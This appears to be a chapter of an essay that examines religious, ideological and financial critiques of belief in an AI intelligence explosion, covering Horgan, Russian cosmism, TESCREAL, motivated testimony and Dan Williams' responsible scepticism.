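In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds", which refers to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. Most of his evidence is from neuroscience. Singularity enthusiasts had estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying a quadrillion connections by ten electrical pulses a second, which gives ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan objected that nobody knows how the pulses carry information. If their exact timing matters,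 or if hormones and genes also help process information, the estimate could be far too low. He also argued that nobody can copy a mind into a computer until somebody deciphers this "neural code".

He may well be right about copying minds, but his argument doesn't apply to machines that improve other machines, because people built language models without understanding the neural code.

Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, replied from the transhumanist side that people can want things that turn out to be true. He added that technological immortality, unlike the religious kind, is at least scientifically possible, as Horgan had conceded. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because many scientifically possible things won't happen for centuries, if ever.

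A belief's resemblance to religion matters more when believers use the religious-sounding part as an argument. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, finds in it the purpose of technological change, and calls the Singularity our "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." If Kurzweil expects a trend to continue because the universe has a purpose, critics can reject that reason without having to explain his belief as a fear of death. They would still have to address his figures on the price of computing, which don't depend on the universe having a purpose.

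Few critics have looked at how believers behave. After reading Horgan, a writer for Scientific American went to a Singularity meeting and found people with an S on their lapel pins eagerly discussing their personal theories of consciousness. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* is more systematic. It examines reactions to a 2010 LessWrong post, which imagined that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. The post caused uproar and anxiety on the forum. The study links the post's argument to older religious ones and finds religious themes in a community that looked down on religion. Some members were clearly frightened by an idea with very little support, but this is evidence about the culture of one community, not about how quickly AI can improve AI.

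### Russian cosmism

Charlie Stross, the novelist who published Naam's guest posts, looked for precursors to the belief. Boing Boing (2011) quotes his account of Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher who wanted humanity to unite to make everyone immortal and resurrect the dead, then settle the oceans and space to make room for them all. Stross asked his readers whether transhumanism was a secular theory or an offshoot of Orthodox Christianity, and whether the answer should affect its validity, but he didn't answer either question himself.

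He was less neutral in a later *Scientific American* essay, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*. He argued that Fyodorov's ideas passed through Russian cosmism, a movement that followed him, into science fiction, through which they reached today's technology billionaires as teenagers. In his view, the result is a quasi-religion that gives the billionaires "an appealing justification for self-enrichment".

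The evidence for this route is thin. Stross points to themes that cosmism shares with science fiction, such as space colonies and immortality, but he doesn't name an early transhumanist who got them from Fyodorov. Even The New Atlantis, which is unsympathetic to transhumanism, was wary of claiming any influence. Genovese, in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, compares the cosmist Aleksandr Bogdanov, who experimented with blood exchange between young and old as a comradely act, to a recent company that charged customers at least $8,000 for something similar. This parallel is more specific, but it doesn't show influence either. Smith, in *In defense of science fiction*, adds that Stross has no credible example of a billionaire mistaking a cautionary tale for a road map.

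A religious ancestry in the broader sense is much easier to establish, and some transhumanists accept it. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, writes that before the Enlightenment people expressed transhumanist aspirations only through religious millennialism, magical medicine and spiritual practices. But the belief has secular ancestors too. Fisher and Severini write that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and generalized this into a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that thought would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

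Philosophers call judging a belief by its origins the genetic fallacy. The LessWrong commenters mocked Stross by arguing that because Pythagoras was a vegetarian, modern vegetarians must belong to a tradition that rejects irrational numbers. One of them added that Fyodorov is relevant if today's transhumanists have inherited one of his mistakes. Fyodorov believed that evolution was leading humanity towards perfection. Anyone who assumes that intelligence naturally keeps rising has made a similar mistake, and Kurzweil's talk of destiny comes close to it. Yudkowsky's argument about brain evolution and the economists' models don't depend on that assumption.

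### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace belief in an intelligence explosion to a family of ideologies they named TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

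In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres asked why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that much of the motivation has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. Their evidence is mainly historical. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society.

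Some of the connections critics draw between transhumanism and today's debate about AI risk are well founded. *a double feature on the extropians* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson as prominent members of the Extropians' online group in the 1990s. Its author, an admirer of the movement, read through the old forum and was surprised by how much it had in common with the current debate.

Membership in the transhumanist movement doesn't explain who believes in an intelligence explosion. Hanson, More and Naam all came from the movement, yet all three have criticised the idea. If transhumanist ideology produced the belief, we would expect them to be among its firmest believers.

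Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things, such as Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research because he thinks it would wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI would cost lives. Brennan grants that the two share some unusual premises, for example that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. The label can help outsiders notice such premises, but it misleads when critics assume that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all. Brennan thinks Torres makes this mistake. The paper itself is more careful, according to Globaia's summary, which notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views.

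Torres has also called TESCREALism a new secular religion. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If this is enough to make a religion, the campaign to abolish smallpox would also count as one, and Brennan sees nothing wrong with religion in that sense.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment. The moral and intellectual objections need separate answers. If people want to build superhuman minds because they rank human beings by intelligence, that is a good reason to distrust their plans for everyone else, but it has no bearing on whether the feedback exponent is above 1. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists,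 but their methods still work.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. A similar complaint applies to forecasts of an explosion in "intelligence" that don't include a way to measure it.

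### When motives matter

If someone stands to gain from a claim, their testimony for it is weaker evidence, but an argument that anyone can check is as strong as before. The value of testimony depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. The next table uses invented numbers and starts with a listener who gives a claim a 20% chance before hearing someone assert it.

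| Who makes the claim | Chance they would make it if true | Chance they would make it if false | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that profits if people believe it | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| An observer with nothing to gain | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Someone who loses money by saying it | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The company's word is almost no evidence here, even if everyone who works there is honest, because a company in that position would nearly always say the same thing whether or not it was true. The same applies to someone whose hope of living forever depends on the claim.

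Governments often rely on testimony of this kind. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General responded to a one-sentence warning about extinction, signed by AI researchers and executives, by proposing a series of measures within two weeks. He said the alarm was loudest from the developers themselves. Fisher and Severini think such deference goes too far, because forecasts about AGI depend not only on technical knowledge but also on assumptions about history and technological change. Hinton has said his concern comes partly from being "mildly depressed".

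Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic face the same problem, since the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It therefore matters a great deal who saw the evidence and what their interests are. This matters much less for Ord's proof about generation times, which any mathematician can check.

In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan listed what Kurzweil was selling, including books, lectures, films, health supplements and university courses that cost as much as $25,000, and wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts. The sales were Horgan's only evidence of insincerity, and he admitted that Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008. He argued more convincingly that the support of smart, accomplished people doesn't make a belief credible, since he knew Catholics and Buddhists who fit that description and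 their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more likely.

Far more money is now involved, and critics have turned to the AI companies. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyzes texts by AI executives and describes a belief that technology is the best way to solve problems, which sometimes becomes a quasi-religious faith.

Financial motives can bias claims about AI in different directions. A company that wants investment has a reason to exaggerate how much its AI speeds up research. A company whose safety policy imposes new duties once research has doubled in speed has a reason to report slightly less than double. Anthropic is in both positions. Andreessen accuses executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would keep out competitors, but as an investor in AI he would profit from fewer regulations. Listing motives therefore won't settle the dispute, and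 can only help outsiders decide which claims to check themselves or ask someone independent to check.

### Right about the direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published in November, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes the believers seriously and calls them "crazy" affectionately, but does not share their confidence. He says they expect that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly lead to systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards.

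Williams rejects the idea that the believers are charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold a technology that didn't work. He points out that AI does work, and that many well-informed people outside the AI companies expect the same things. Horgan would reply that there are well-informed Catholics too. Williams gives more weight to the arguments and trends, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. He also mentions the believers' forecasting record, which is good on AI's abilities but, as the previous section explained, is weak evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

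Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Like Thorstad, he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against the believers. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than they expect. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

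This is a much fairer way to treat believers than explaining their belief by their fears or their teenage reading. However, direction and speed are harder to separate than Williams suggests. Being right about the direction of self-improvement could mean only that AI helps to improve AI, the weak version of the belief, which few sceptics now deny. The middle version also requires the feedback to exceed its threshold, so someone who is right about the direction but slightly overestimates the strength of the feedback could be entirely wrong about an explosion.

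### The believers' own list of criticisms

Believers have sometimes made it hard to tell how well their view stands up to criticism. In November 2011, lukeprog posted a list of criticisms of the intelligence explosion on LessWrong, each with a response. Readers who mostly shared his view were unimpressed. One called it "the kid version" and asked where the good opposing arguments were. Stuart Armstrong suggested renaming it "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". Giles said the format made it seem that lukeprog would not list a criticism until he had an answer to it. He advised writing the most convincing attack possible first and adding responses later.

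In the highest-rated comment, a reader argued that safety work doesn't need an intelligence explosion to justify it, because people could lose control of the future slowly as well as quickly. Another reader thought that a prediction several decades ahead, with no clear milestones on the way, was no better than a wild guess. Someone responded with milestones for general AI, including programs that fix bugs, chatbots that win Turing tests and AI that produces original, valuable work. AI has since reached all three without needing to improve itself.

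Antigonus said the post read like "singularity apologetics" and made the most important criticism in the thread, that better designers may still take longer over each new step. Another user linked to essays by Hanson and himself, and "boldly" claimed that his own criticisms were better than those of well-known figures in technology. Someone replied that this wasn't such a bold claim, given the arguments on the page. Lukeprog agreed and said he was adding more arguments over time. One of his additions was a reader's complaint that the subject had too much theory and not enough empirical evidence.
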